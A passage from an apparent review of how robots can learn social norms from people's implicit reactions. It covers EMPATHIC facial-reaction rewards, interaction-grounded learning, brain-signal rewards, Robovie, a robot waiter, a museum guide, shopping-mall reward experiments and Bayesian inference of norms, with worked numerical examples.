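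Before training a model, six of the researchers tried to rank the three objects by value themselves, watching the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. Their mean score was 0.209. Five of the six scored above 0, but only one, at 0.569, did so by a statistically significant margin. The faces therefore contained the information, but most of the researchers could not reliably extract it.

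### The features and the loss

The model's input was facial muscle movement and head position, which OpenFace software measured from the video 30 times a second. To detect nods and shakes, the researchers subtracted each person's average head position and measured how fast the head moved back and forth. They then combined neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each feature, because averaging might have hidden a brief eyebrow movement.

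They also had to decide how much of the recording to use for each event. People mostly reacted between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, and frowns and nods typically began about a second and a half after it. An automatic search tried different windows within this range. The best window ran from the event through the next 12 combined frames, so the final model did not use anticipatory reactions and always produced its output after a delay.

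From each window, a neural network estimated the probabilities that the event was worth −5, −1 or +6. Training minimised this loss, a measure of how wrong the network was:

L = −y · log softmax(z) − λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

In the first term, z is the network's raw scores for the three values, softmax turns them into probabilities, and y marks the correct value. The second term repeats the calculation with only two categories, gain and loss. In the third, a records the smiles, frowns and other gestures that two of the researchers marked in the videos, and o is the network's prediction of those marks. This extra task helped the network learn more from a small dataset. The search set λ₁ to 2 and λ₂ to 1.

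The second term penalizes the network more for confusing a negative reward with a positive one than for confusing a small negative reward with a large one. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, which has a reward of −1, and the network gives that value a probability of 0.3. The first term is 1.20 however the remaining 0.7 is divided. If the network puts 0.5 on −5 and 0.2 on +6, the total probability of a negative reward is 0.8, and the second term adds only 0.45. If it puts 0.2 on −5 and 0.5 on +6, that total falls to 0.5, and the second term adds 1.39.

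The researchers' analysis of the videos is also evidence against fixed tables. Smiles were among the most common gestures but were not strongly related to either good or bad events. Single gestures were also of little use for telling a $1 loss from a $5 one.

### From reactions to a ranking

The agent did not feed the network's output straight into its policy. It kept a probability for each possible way of assigning the three values to the three objects, and updated these with Bayes' rule:

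P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is one of the six possible rankings, q is the event, x is the person's reaction, and P(m) is the probability of the ranking before the event. Suppose all six rankings start equally likely. The taxi hits a parked car, the observer frowns, and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. Each ranking's probability is then multiplied by the probability the network gave to the value that ranking assigns to parked cars. Next the taxi picks up a passenger, the observer nods, and the network gives 0.1 to −5, 0.2 to −1 and 0.7 to +6.

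| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | After the frown | After the nod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 25% | 47% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 25% | 13% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 15% | 28% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 15% | 4% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 10% | 5% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 10% | 3% |

After two reactions, the correct ranking is the most probable, and the second most probable differs only in swapping the two losses. Cui and colleagues had trouble with the same pair. Of the six starting points they tried, the hardest to recover from put 90% of the probability on the ranking with the losses swapped. The calculation found the correct ranking from four of the six starting points once it had enough data.

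This method makes credit assignment much easier than it would be in a care home. The agent knew when a scoring event had happened and which object was involved, so it had to learn only what the object was worth. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other things from faces, including whether each move was the best one available. Those models memorised their training data and failed on new recordings, probably because a person's face looked almost the same at consecutive moments that had different right answers. A care-home robot that cuts through a conversation also makes a series of moves, and it has no list of the events that might matter.

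### Three tests of EMPATHIC

The researchers first tested the model on held-out recordings of the same 17 people. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance, both with the extra task of predicting gestures (p = 0.0024) and without it (p = 0.0207). It tended to do badly with participants the researchers had also found hard to read.

In the second test, the taxi learned during the session from the live reactions of ten new people. After each event, it updated its estimate of how likely each ranking was and followed the policy that looked best under the most likely one. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would have, and in seven the ranking it rated most likely at the end was one that leads to the best behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran this test informally in their own homes, with unpaid friends who had not practised the game. They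 suspect these conditions made the results worse. The sample is small, but this was the only one of the three tests in which the agent used people's reactions to change its behaviour.

The third test used a different task, in which fourteen of the original participants had watched a robot arm sort objects on a table, earning $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for anything else. The researchers adapted the taxi model to rate how positive each moment of a person's reaction was, then averaged the ratings over each of eight arm movements and then across people. The resulting ranking of the movements correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

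The model could move from the taxi task to a robot arm partly because its only input was the person's reaction. A model that also took in the taxi's position could not have made that move. However, the model had already trained on the faces of the people in the robot-arm test, and the result depended on pooling their reactions. A care-home robot would encounter new people and a new task together on its first day, a combination Cui and colleagues never tested.

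The payments also limit the results, because participants' faces showed how they felt about a payoff, and none of them had reason to object on anyone else's behalf. A model trained on these reactions might recognise a resident's annoyance at a broken norm, or it might have learned something specific to losing a bet. Testing this would require recordings of people watching a robot break norms, labelled according to the community's judgement instead of a score. The participants also sat in a quiet room with nothing to do except watch the agent, and few residents will watch a tea-carrying robot that closely.

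### Interaction-grounded learning

A resident may have her own signals, such as tapping her cup when she wants the robot to go away, and no training set will include them. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* whether an agent could work out what such signals mean without labels. The agent sees a situation x, takes an action a and receives a signal y. The signal reflects a hidden reward r, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. The agent has to learn a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which turns signals into estimates of r.

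It can't simply look for the policy with the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that treats every signal as approval would make every policy look perfect. Xie and colleagues compare each policy with one that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under their assumptions, the difference in decoded reward is

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

V is how often a policy is right. Δψ is the decoder's average output when the action was right, minus its average when it was wrong. Δψ is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that swaps approval and disapproval.

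The sign can flip because a policy worse than random and a backwards decoder each contribute a negative factor, and their product is positive. Suppose one of ten possible actions is right, so a random policy is right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong with a decoder that is exactly backwards scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the correct pair scores higher. With two actions, a random policy is right half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so the agent can't tell which is correct. The method therefore needs random actions to be wrong more often than not.

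That is a problem for learning social norms, because most of what a robot does in a care home bothers nobody. If random behaviour were acceptable 80% of the time, the correct pair would score 0.2 and the backwards pair 0.8, so the robot would interpret frowns as approval and try to provoke more of them.

The method also assumes that the signal contains information about the reward and that, once the reward is fixed, the signal does not depend on the situation or the action (conditional independence). Under the second assumption, a resident would have to frown the same way at a robot that cut through her conversation and at one that spilled her tea, if both actions had the same reward. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the most restrictive assumption, and think it reasonable for some problems but not others.

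They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The agent guessed which digit an image showed, then received an image of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told it what these replies meant. After 60,000 examples it identified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for an agent that received the reward directly. In a version that learned as it guessed, the agent began with 4,000 random guesses, and that much random behaviour could be a problem for a robot in a care home.

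Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, relaxed the independence assumption by allowing the signal to depend on the action and learning a separate decoder for each action. The signal must still contain more than the situation and the action, or the agent can't learn from it whether the action was right. To determine which decoded values mean success and which mean failure, the method needs a baseline policy that the designers know to be either clearly good or clearly bad for each action. Designers of a care-home robot could therefore start from ordinary behaviour that they know to be mostly acceptable, so that the robot doesn't learn to seek frowns.

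They tested this on simulated brain scans of a person thinking of one of three numbers, based on real human data. The agent guessed the number, and the resulting signal mixed the person's perception of the guess with their judgement of it. The 2021 method stayed at chance, about 33%. The new method reached 89% with 1% noise in the signal, but only 64% with 10% noise.

The new method still assumes that the same action and reward produce the same kind of signal in every situation. People who laugh at their phones at random only add noise, but the decoder can go wrong if a crowded room makes people smile more and also makes a robot's shortcut more annoying. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the decoder to satisfy the independence assumption as closely as possible, and report better results than earlier methods in several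 simulated tasks.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows users to react differently to the same result, as residents surely would. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends this to tasks with several steps, but only when the reward comes at the end. It leaves to future work feedback during the task, such as a frown when the robot is halfway across the room.

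### Brain signals and vision-language models

When people notice an error, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. The response is involuntary, so a polite person could not hide it with a smile. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis from December 2025, Kim used these responses as a reward. A neural network estimated the probability p that a two-second recording contained an error response, and the reward was 1 − p. Kim combined this with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions.

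The agent was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Late in training, arms that used the brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. Arms that received only the task rewards and collision penalties never succeeded, while arms with a detailed, hand-designed reward succeeded in 54%. Kim calls the brain-signal results comparable to those from the hand-designed reward. But the size of the gap is uncertain because success varied between runs, with standard deviations of 39 and 45 percentage points.

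Nobody watched the arm during training; Kim replayed signals from an older dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot. The simulation presumably determined when the arm had made a mistake that deserved an error response. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from a judgement even after it has passed through noisy brain recordings, which the network classified correctly about 70% to 90% of the time for most people. It doesn't show that people would have objected to the arm's movements. Everyday use would also require residents to agree to wear electrodes.

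A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, might serve as a reaction mapping without special training. A robot could give it a clip of the last few seconds and ask whether the resident objected, and to what. Unlike EMPATHIC's network, the model would receive the context as well as the face.

Roboticists have mostly used these models to monitor the task instead. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes using them as success detectors as common, and adds a trained classifier to improve failure detection. Such a system could notice a dropped cup, but it would probably count a tea delivery as a success even if the robot passed between people who were talking.

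*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (May 2026), a preliminary study, used vision-language models to read people's emotions while they worked with a robot. Its user study found that reading emotions well did not by itself restore people's trust after the robot had failed. Recognising an emotion is also only part of a reaction mapping, because the robot still has to convert the emotion into a score and decide which action the score applies to.

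*WildReward* (2026) scores a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 using the messages that people send after them. A 4 requires clear positive emotion, as in "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" When the message shows no clear attitude, the instructions allow the scorer to judge the answer directly and give it a 4 if it is good or a 1 if it is misleading or unsafe. A robot that couldn't read a person's face could likewise judge its own behaviour, but only if it already knew the norm it was trying to learn.

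## Robots that adapted their manners to the person in front of them

Most of the agents described so far learned jobs such as driving a taxi or sorting cans. Researchers have also used people's bodily signals to change a robot's manners, such as how close it stands, how often it meets someone's eye and how it approaches a table.

A robot that adapts in this way may be learning about comfort (how at ease one person feels with it), engagement (how much attention that person pays to it) or appropriateness (whether its behaviour fits the norms of the place). Appropriateness also depends on people the robot isn't serving. Suppose the care-home robot brings one resident her tea ahead of six others who are queueing for theirs. She may feel comfortable and give the robot her full attention, even though it has broken the norm of queueing.

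### Robovie and the right distance

In *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues tested a robot called Robovie-II with twelve people. The robot learned from what the researchers call "minute body signals", and adjusted its distance from the person, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements to suit them.

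Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), in *Adapting a robot's linguistic style based on socially-aware reinforcement learning*, explain that the robot estimated discomfort from how much the person moved and how long they looked at it, and tried to keep that discomfort low. A simple score of this type, in which moving about and looking away both count as discomfort, would be

discomfort = a × movement − b × share of time spent looking at the robot

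where a and b set how much each signal matters. Let a be 1 per centimetre and b be 20. Someone who shifts 10 cm and looks at the robot half the time scores 10 − 10 = 0. Someone who shifts 30 cm and looks at it a quarter of the time scores 30 − 5 = 25.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses such scores to change the robot's settings a little at a time, in whichever direction seems to improve the score. The robot can find that direction by trying small variations. Suppose it is standing 100 cm away and meeting the person's gaze 60% of the time, and it tries these four:

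| Distance | Eye contact | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 50% | 22 |
| 90 cm | 70% | 18 |
| 110 cm | 50% | 12 |
| 110 cm | 70% | 8 |

Discomfort averages 20 at the shorter distance and 10 at the longer one. It averages 17 with less eye contact and 13 with more. Moving back reduces discomfort two and a half times as much as increasing eye contact, so the robot might move back 10 cm and raise eye contact by 4 percentage points. It then tries new variations around these settings.

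Each score covers a stretch of interaction under one group of settings, so the robot doesn't have to decide which movement prompted a glance. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem, but the robot learns slowly because it gets only one score per stretch.

Mitsunaga and colleagues concluded that the method let the robot adapt to individual preferences. The method depends on the person's movement and gaze changing with their comfort. Habitual fidgeting causes little trouble, since it adds about the same amount to every score and cancels out when the robot compares them. But if someone moves and looks around just as much whatever the robot does, the scores don't show which settings are better, and the settings drift. Worse, if a curious person walks around the robot to inspect it whenever it stands where she likes it, the robot will learn to stand somewhere else. The search can also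 settle on a tolerable distance when the person would have preferred a very different one, because it tries only nearby settings.

Robovie adjusted its behaviour to make one person comfortable. Brown and colleagues point out that no distance is right for everyone, because people's preferences vary with the situation, their culture and their personality. The gaze part of Robovie's score also measures attention as well as comfort, so the stares of the customers in the airport café queue would have counted in the cleaning robot's favour, although their moving apart would have counted against it.

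Researchers could check how personal the learned settings were by having participants swap robots. The robots had learned individual comfort if each person preferred the one that had adapted to them, or preferences the group shared if everyone was equally happy with anyone's robot.

### The robo-waiter

*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* compared facial expressions and speech as sources of reward. The researchers first trained the robot on an online survey of how people thought a robot waiter should approach a customer. Then 21 participants played the customer with several versions of the robot. One behaved at random, one used only its survey training, one also adapted to the customer's spoken responses, and one adapted to facial expressions. The supplementary data cover four tasks with each version. The researchers recorded both kinds of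 feedback throughout, but each adaptive version learned from only one.

According to the study's abstract, participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and their positioning as more appropriate. Gunes and Churamani, who helped run the experiment, report in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) that participants liked the speech version best and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani conclude that adapting to facial expressions alone is not enough when a robot has a task to do.

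That conclusion is plausible, but the rating is weak evidence for it, because a robot that ignores speech will do badly on a question about adapting to what people say. It would be fairer to compare the versions on whether the waiter stopped in the right place, and both adaptive versions did better at that than the version that had only the survey training. The researchers did not test a version that used speech and faces together, though Gunes and Churamani think it could do even better.

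They also give reasons for and against using faces as feedback. When they tried standard face-reading models on people doing office-like tasks, the models labelled concentration as surprise or negative feeling. A robot waiter with such a model might back away from a customer who was only studying the menu. In favour of faces, they note that people who give deliberate feedback tend to praise more than they criticise, sometimes ignore mistakes and comment less over time.

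Of the robots in this section, the waiter most plausibly learned about appropriateness, because its initial training used many people's judgements of what was appropriate. The later adaptation is harder to classify, because it moved the robot away from the survey's answers and towards whatever one customer responded to, and the same customer then rated the result. The improvement could mean that the survey had missed part of the norm, perhaps because an approach in person feels different from a description on a screen, or that each customer had their own taste. Researchers could find out by showing recordings of the adapted approaches to other people, such as those who answered the survey. If only the customer preferred the new approach, the robot had learned what made that customer comfortable.

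Adaptation has had mixed results even as a way to please one person. Gunes and Churamani describe a study of a robotic wellbeing coach in which the 20 participants clearly preferred a version that kept personalising its behaviour. In another experiment they describe, people preferred a robot tutor that kept varying its supportive remarks to one that settled on the remarks that seemed to suit them, and they solved logic puzzles more efficiently with it. A search like Robovie's, which converges on one group of settings, may therefore become tiresome.

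### The museum guide

Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, studied Lindsey, a robot tour guide at a museum in Lincoln, England. Over an earlier period of 103 days, Lindsey had started more than 2,300 tours, but visitors had completed only about 18% of them. The researchers wanted the robot to learn how to keep people interested.

A neural network used video from the camera in the robot's head to estimate visitors' engagement about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave a low score to a girl looking elsewhere, a medium score to a man photographing the robot and a high score to a man looking at the robot's screen. The software averaged these scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and sorted the average into low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the matching third of the scale. The robot could change the order of the exhibits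 and decide whether to give a longer description. It added a bonus to actions it had rarely tried, to encourage experimentation.

The robot learned for eight weeks, beginning in December 2021, and then went back to its original fixed tour for two weeks for comparison. While it was learning, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour and were about 30% more likely to finish. Both figures fell when the fixed tour returned. That makes it less likely that the increases came from visitors becoming keener on museums after lockdown, although the researchers did not assign visitors to the two kinds of tour at random.

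Detected engagement, which the robot was supposed to increase, was lower during the learning period than before or after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect. Masks could explain the difference from the final two weeks only if visitors wore them less by then. The average could also have fallen because bored visitors who would previously have left stayed on the tour.

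The reward may be a further cause. It was always positive, so every extra action added to the total, and the researchers acknowledge that this favoured longer tours. Low, medium and high engagement brought average rewards of about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. If the robot received one reward per exhibit, it would get 2.5 for five exhibits at medium engagement but only about 1.7 for two at high engagement, so a long tour that held moderate interest could score higher than a short one that held strong interest.

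On the fixed tour, the robot also asked visitors whether they wanted more detail, while the learning robot decided for them. Some people may have stayed longer with the learning robot because it no longer gave them a convenient moment to leave.

Lindsey learned to keep visitors on the tour. Its reward did not indicate whether it was blocking other people's view of an exhibit or talking over a school group. Researchers could find out whether longer tours were also more comfortable by asking visitors afterwards whether they had wanted to leave sooner. To test whether Lindsey had learned social norms, they would have to record how people outside the tour reacted.

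Ritschel and colleagues avoided part of the problem with the reward by basing it on changes in the listener's engagement. Their storytelling robot learns to adjust how extraverted it sounds. If engagement goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.1, the difference between final and initial engagement. Prolonging the story therefore adds no reward unless the listener becomes more engaged. However, in their simulation they also gave the robot a reward of 0.5 whenever engagement stayed the same, which would again favour longer sessions if the robot could choose when to stop. They reported results from simulated listeners and built a prototype for real ones.

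### Three rewards in a shopping mall

The choice of reward can change a robot's manners even when everything else stays the same. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. A learning algorithm chose whether the robot spoke slowly, normally or fast, and whether it was concise or detailed. The researchers tried three rewards, each over 467 to 480 conversations. One depended on the visitor's rating, another on whether the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks, and the third on whether it had at least two exchanges. People supplied the ratings or judged the conversations by watching them, so the robot did not have to interpret body language.

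| Reward for | Most successful speech | Success rate | Speech chosen most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, concise | 63% | Normal, detailed |
| A farewell or thanks | Normal, concise | 39% | Normal, concise |
| At least two exchanges | Fast, detailed | 60% | Slow, concise |

Fast, detailed speech led to at least two exchanges in 70 of 117 conversations, but when the robot used it under the farewell reward, none of the eight conversations ended politely. That is a small sample. Even if 30% of such conversations ended politely, a run of eight with no polite ending would happen about 6% of the time. Slow, concise speech also led to two exchanges about as often as fast, detailed speech did. The experiment shows that the rewards led to different choices, but it is less clear which way of speaking was best for each reward.

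A farewell is the closest of these measures to a social norm, since many people expect a conversation to end with one. But visitors might leave without saying goodbye because the robot bored them, they were in a hurry, or they didn't think they had to say it to a machine.

### Predicting what people think of a robot's route

People's reactions are harder for a robot to interpret when it is moving than when it is standing still, because they may be reacting to an obstacle or to somebody else. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, measured how well a model could infer people's impressions of a robot in this situation. Sixty people followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. It led them properly for 40 seconds at a time, then either spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. The simulation paused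 regularly so that people could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were.

The researchers then had other people and several machine-learning models predict the ratings from the eight seconds before each pause. They measured success with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a predictor finds most examples of a category without many false alarms. For competence, human judges scored 0.16 when they saw only a rendering of the follower's face, about the same as random guessing. They scored 0.28 when they saw a map of how everyone had moved, which also showed where the follower was looking, and 0.29 with both. The best model scored 0.23 from the face, 0.37 from the movement data and 0.38 from both. Adding facial expressions to the movement data therefore improved predictions very little.

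For people outside their training data, the models averaged 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.62 when they only had to separate poor ratings from the rest. Much of that increase probably comes from the easier task, since random guessing also does better with two categories than with five. The researchers also tested a real robot in two indoor spaces on a university campus, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow it. People's faces were often hidden from its cameras, so the models used only movement. They scored 0.61 at identifying poor competence ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between people, so a model that worked well for one follower could fail badly for another.

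A model given the robot's position and goal can predict a low rating without any data about the follower when the robot is spinning or going the wrong way. This is useful for detecting mistakes, but it is a different ability from interpreting a person's reaction.

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*. Their model uses the same virtual-reality data and treats the robot's turning and its progress towards the goal as causes of its perceived competence, and the follower's movement as an effect. An ordinary statistical model might find that people who stand close to the robot rate it highly, but moving someone closer would not necessarily raise their opinion of it. The causal model scored 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier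 ones, because Diehl and colleagues counted a middling rating of 3 as low and Zhang and colleagues did not.

When the model predicts a low rating, the system searches for the smallest change in the robot's motion that should lead to a high one. In an online study, people's ratings of the robot's competence rose by 83% when its poor behaviour was replaced this way. People's judgements therefore shaped the robot's motion, but they came from deliberate ratings rather than non-verbal cues.

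Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, moved the model to a real robot patrolling corridors. The model agreed closely with human labels of competent and incompetent driving, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Letting the model correct the robot's movements helped the robot turn corners and avoid obstacles. But there were no people in these trials, and the researchers had removed the variable for human movement, so the model was measuring how directly and smoothly the robot drove.

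Such a robot could do very badly in the care home. A straight path between two residents who are talking requires little turning and allows steady progress towards the goal, so the model would probably rate it as competent. Diehl and colleagues also left out the positions of other pedestrians to keep the model simple, so it can't distinguish a gap between two residents from an empty stretch of floor. To test whether perceived competence and appropriateness differ, researchers could have the robot take an efficient path between two people who are talking, then ask the person following it how competent it seemed and the two people it interrupted how appropriately it behaved.

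### Social navigation in 2025 and 2026

Recent navigation systems are better at reading people's bodies, but they mostly use this information to plan a path. In *HUMAIN*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on camera images and the positions of people's heads, torsos, arms and legs. A smaller model then learned to reproduce its results from images alone, so it could run on a robot. The system improved on earlier methods by an average of 29.8% across measures of how well it predicted the robot's path. Someone's hips may show that they are about to turn, which helps the robot keep out of their way. But the system learns from recorded paths, and the robot does not change its behaviour if someone winces at it. Like any robot that learns by copying, it may pick up habits as well as norms.

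Other researchers design the manners themselves. *Look Further* (2026) gives a robot in residential buildings a simple, hand-designed movement pattern so that it responds to people predictably and from further away. *RANGER* (November 2026) trains navigation skills in simulation and guides the robot through a narrow corridor while keeping at least 0.53 m from pedestrians. Its researchers list as a limitation that they designed the objectives by hand "rather than autonomously discovering social norms from human behavior". Their simulated pedestrians also don't fully respond to the robot, so it can't learn from reactions the simulator doesn't produce, such as a frown or a sidestep.

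Learning among real people avoids that problem but takes much longer. During its weeks in the museum, Lindsey tried only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action, even though it had far fewer choices than a robot crossing a crowded room.

*SensHRPS* (2025) investigates whether a person's gaze can reveal when a tall humanoid robot is uncomfortably close. The researchers place the robot at fixed distances, hoping to find thresholds that future robots could adapt to. They describe the use of implicit physiological signals in this area as still limited, two decades after Robovie first adjusted its distance in response to people's movements and gaze.

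### Telling comfort, engagement and norms apart

Comfort, engagement and appropriateness often go together, because people tend to dislike a robot breaking a norm. To tell them apart, a test needs situations in which they conflict. Suppose a care-home robot has learned from one resident's reactions, and the residents expect it to serve tea in order and avoid blocking the television.

| Situation | If it learned her comfort | If it learned to hold attention | If it learned the norms |
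|---|---|---|---|
| She beckons it past the tea queue | Serves her at once | Serves her and stays to talk | Serves whoever is next |
| She is watching television and it has to cross the room | Keeps the distance she likes | Passes where she will look at it | Passes behind the chairs |
| Someone new sits in her place | Keeps her preferred distance, which may not suit the newcomer | Repeats whatever held her attention | Follows the norms from its first trip |

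Researchers would need to establish the norms without relying on the reactions that trained the robot. They could count how often residents and staff follow each norm, as Terwilliger and colleagues did in the campus hallway, and ask residents who had not met the robot whether they would object if anyone broke it. They would also need a second home with a different custom, such as one where residents beckon whenever they want tea. A robot trained in that home should come when a resident beckons. If it waited for a queue in both homes, its politeness in the first may have had nothing to do with what it learned from the residents.

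## From individual reactions to a shared norm

A robot can learn how close one resident likes it to stand and still know little about what the rest of the home expects. To learn a norm from disapproval, it has to work out what type of act the person objects to, whether others would object too, and in which situations. It also needs to learn from how people react to each other's behaviour, because otherwise it can only discover that an act is offensive by doing it.

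In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell treat such skills as normative competence, which they distinguish from knowing a list of norms or laws. A normatively competent agent can tell what a community punishes now and predict how that will change. They compare this with Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined observer whose judgement people consult before they act. Competence does not guarantee compliance, since a good con artist also reads norms very well.

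### Who objects, and where

Suppose one resident has frowned five times when the robot passed close to her chair. If the home has a norm against passing that close, she might frown with a probability of 0.8 each time. But she might frown just as often if there were no norm and she disliked the robot, so her five frowns don't change the relative odds of the two explanations. Then a second resident frowns when the robot passes close to him. The probability of that is again 0.8 under a norm, but only the background rate, say 0.1, if the first resident alone minded. His single frown shifts the odds towards a norm by a factor of eight, provided he wasn't copying her.

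It also matters whether the person frowning has anything at stake. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish retaliation, in which people punish what they personally consider wrong, from third-party punishment, in which they punish what the group classes as wrong. A frown from someone across the room is therefore better evidence of a norm than a frown from the person the robot interrupted. If people tolerate retaliation only when it fits a shared standard, that tolerance is part of how the group enforces its norms, so a robot could also learn something from whether the other residents nod along with the interrupted person's complaint or roll their eyes.

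Communities differ in both what they punish and how they punish it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules of enforcement "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A robot that expects 80% of violations to draw a frown will conclude that almost everything is allowed in a home where nobody frowns at guests.

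A norm may also apply in only one kind of place. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. The researchers then took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared on only one place's list, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

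These counts probably exaggerate how local norms are, because an action that just missed the top ten somewhere else still counted as unique. When the researchers instead asked people whether prescriptions from other places applied, people rejected them only about half the time. Still, prohibitions seem to carry over between places better than prescriptions do. This helps a robot that learns from frowns, since frowns mostly reveal prohibitions and don't show what to do instead.

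### A worked example with three norms

Suppose the care-home robot assigns equal probability to three possible norms: no passing between people who are talking, no passing within a metre of anyone, and no beeping. An act that breaks the true norm draws a frown with probability 0.8, and any other act draws one with probability 0.1.

The robot passes silently between two people talking, half a metre from each, and gets a frown. The probability of a frown was 0.8 under each of the two norms about passing, but only 0.1 under the beeping norm. Multiplying each norm's starting probability by these numbers and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 47%, 47% and 6%. The frown almost rules out the beeping norm but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because the robot broke both at once.

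It then passes half a metre from a resident reading alone and gets no frown. The probability of no frown would be 0.2 under the one-metre norm and 0.9 under either of the others. The products are now 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the talkers norm, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the one-metre norm and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the beeping norm. Rescaled, they are about 74%, 16% and 9%.

The robot could work out which norm applies by watching someone else. Suppose two people are talking three metres apart, and a visitor walks silently between them, a metre and a half from each, and gets a frown. Only the norm against walking between talkers forbids what the visitor did, so the frown is evidence for that norm.

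| Evidence so far | No passing between talkers | No passing within a metre | No beeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Frown from the talkers | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| No frown from the reader | 74% | 16% | 9% |
| Frown at the visitor | 96% | 3% | 1% |

These results depend on how well the robot can read people. If it instead used the average frown counts from the dance lesson, 0.53 and 0.21, as its probabilities, the first two observations would bring the probability of the talkers norm to only 50%. The reader's calm face would also be weaker evidence against the one-metre norm if there were an even chance that she was too absorbed in her book to notice the robot. The probability of that norm would then be 35% instead of 16%.

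A more basic weakness is that the three probabilities always add up to 100%, so the robot can become very confident in the best-fitting of the three norms even when the true norm is something else, such as keeping out of the common room during quiet hour.

### Combining instruction with evaluation

Deliberate teachers can speed this up by showing the robot what to do as well as judging what it did. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot used both methods without prompting, and chose between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The researchers represented the norms for a given context as a reward function. Their algorithm used both kinds of feedback to look for the reward function whose policies were most likely to satisfy the norms the teacher had in mind.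 *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that combines instructed actions with numerical ratings.

An instruction can be strong evidence. In the worked example, suppose that after the reader does not frown, a nurse points the robot along a route half a metre behind the reader's chair. If she would choose this route half the time when the norm she had in mind allowed it, but only one time in twenty when that norm forbade it, her gesture raises the odds of the talkers norm over the one-metre norm tenfold, from 4.5:1 to 45:1.

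In a simulated navigation task, the robot learned to reach its goal with few norm violations. It learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of correcting its path through each room. Feedback about a whole room covers many situations at once, but it can be too broad. If a nurse waves the robot out of the lounge because two people are talking there, the robot should not conclude that lounges are forbidden.

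Both projects study people who are deliberately teaching a robot, so they address how it generalises from clear feedback but not whether the community shares the teacher's norms.

### Learning from what people avoid

A community can have norms that nobody has announced. According to Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, an outsider can find them by looking for actions that people reliably avoid even though they would gain from them, or that people reliably punish. Researchers have built learners that use each kind of evidence.

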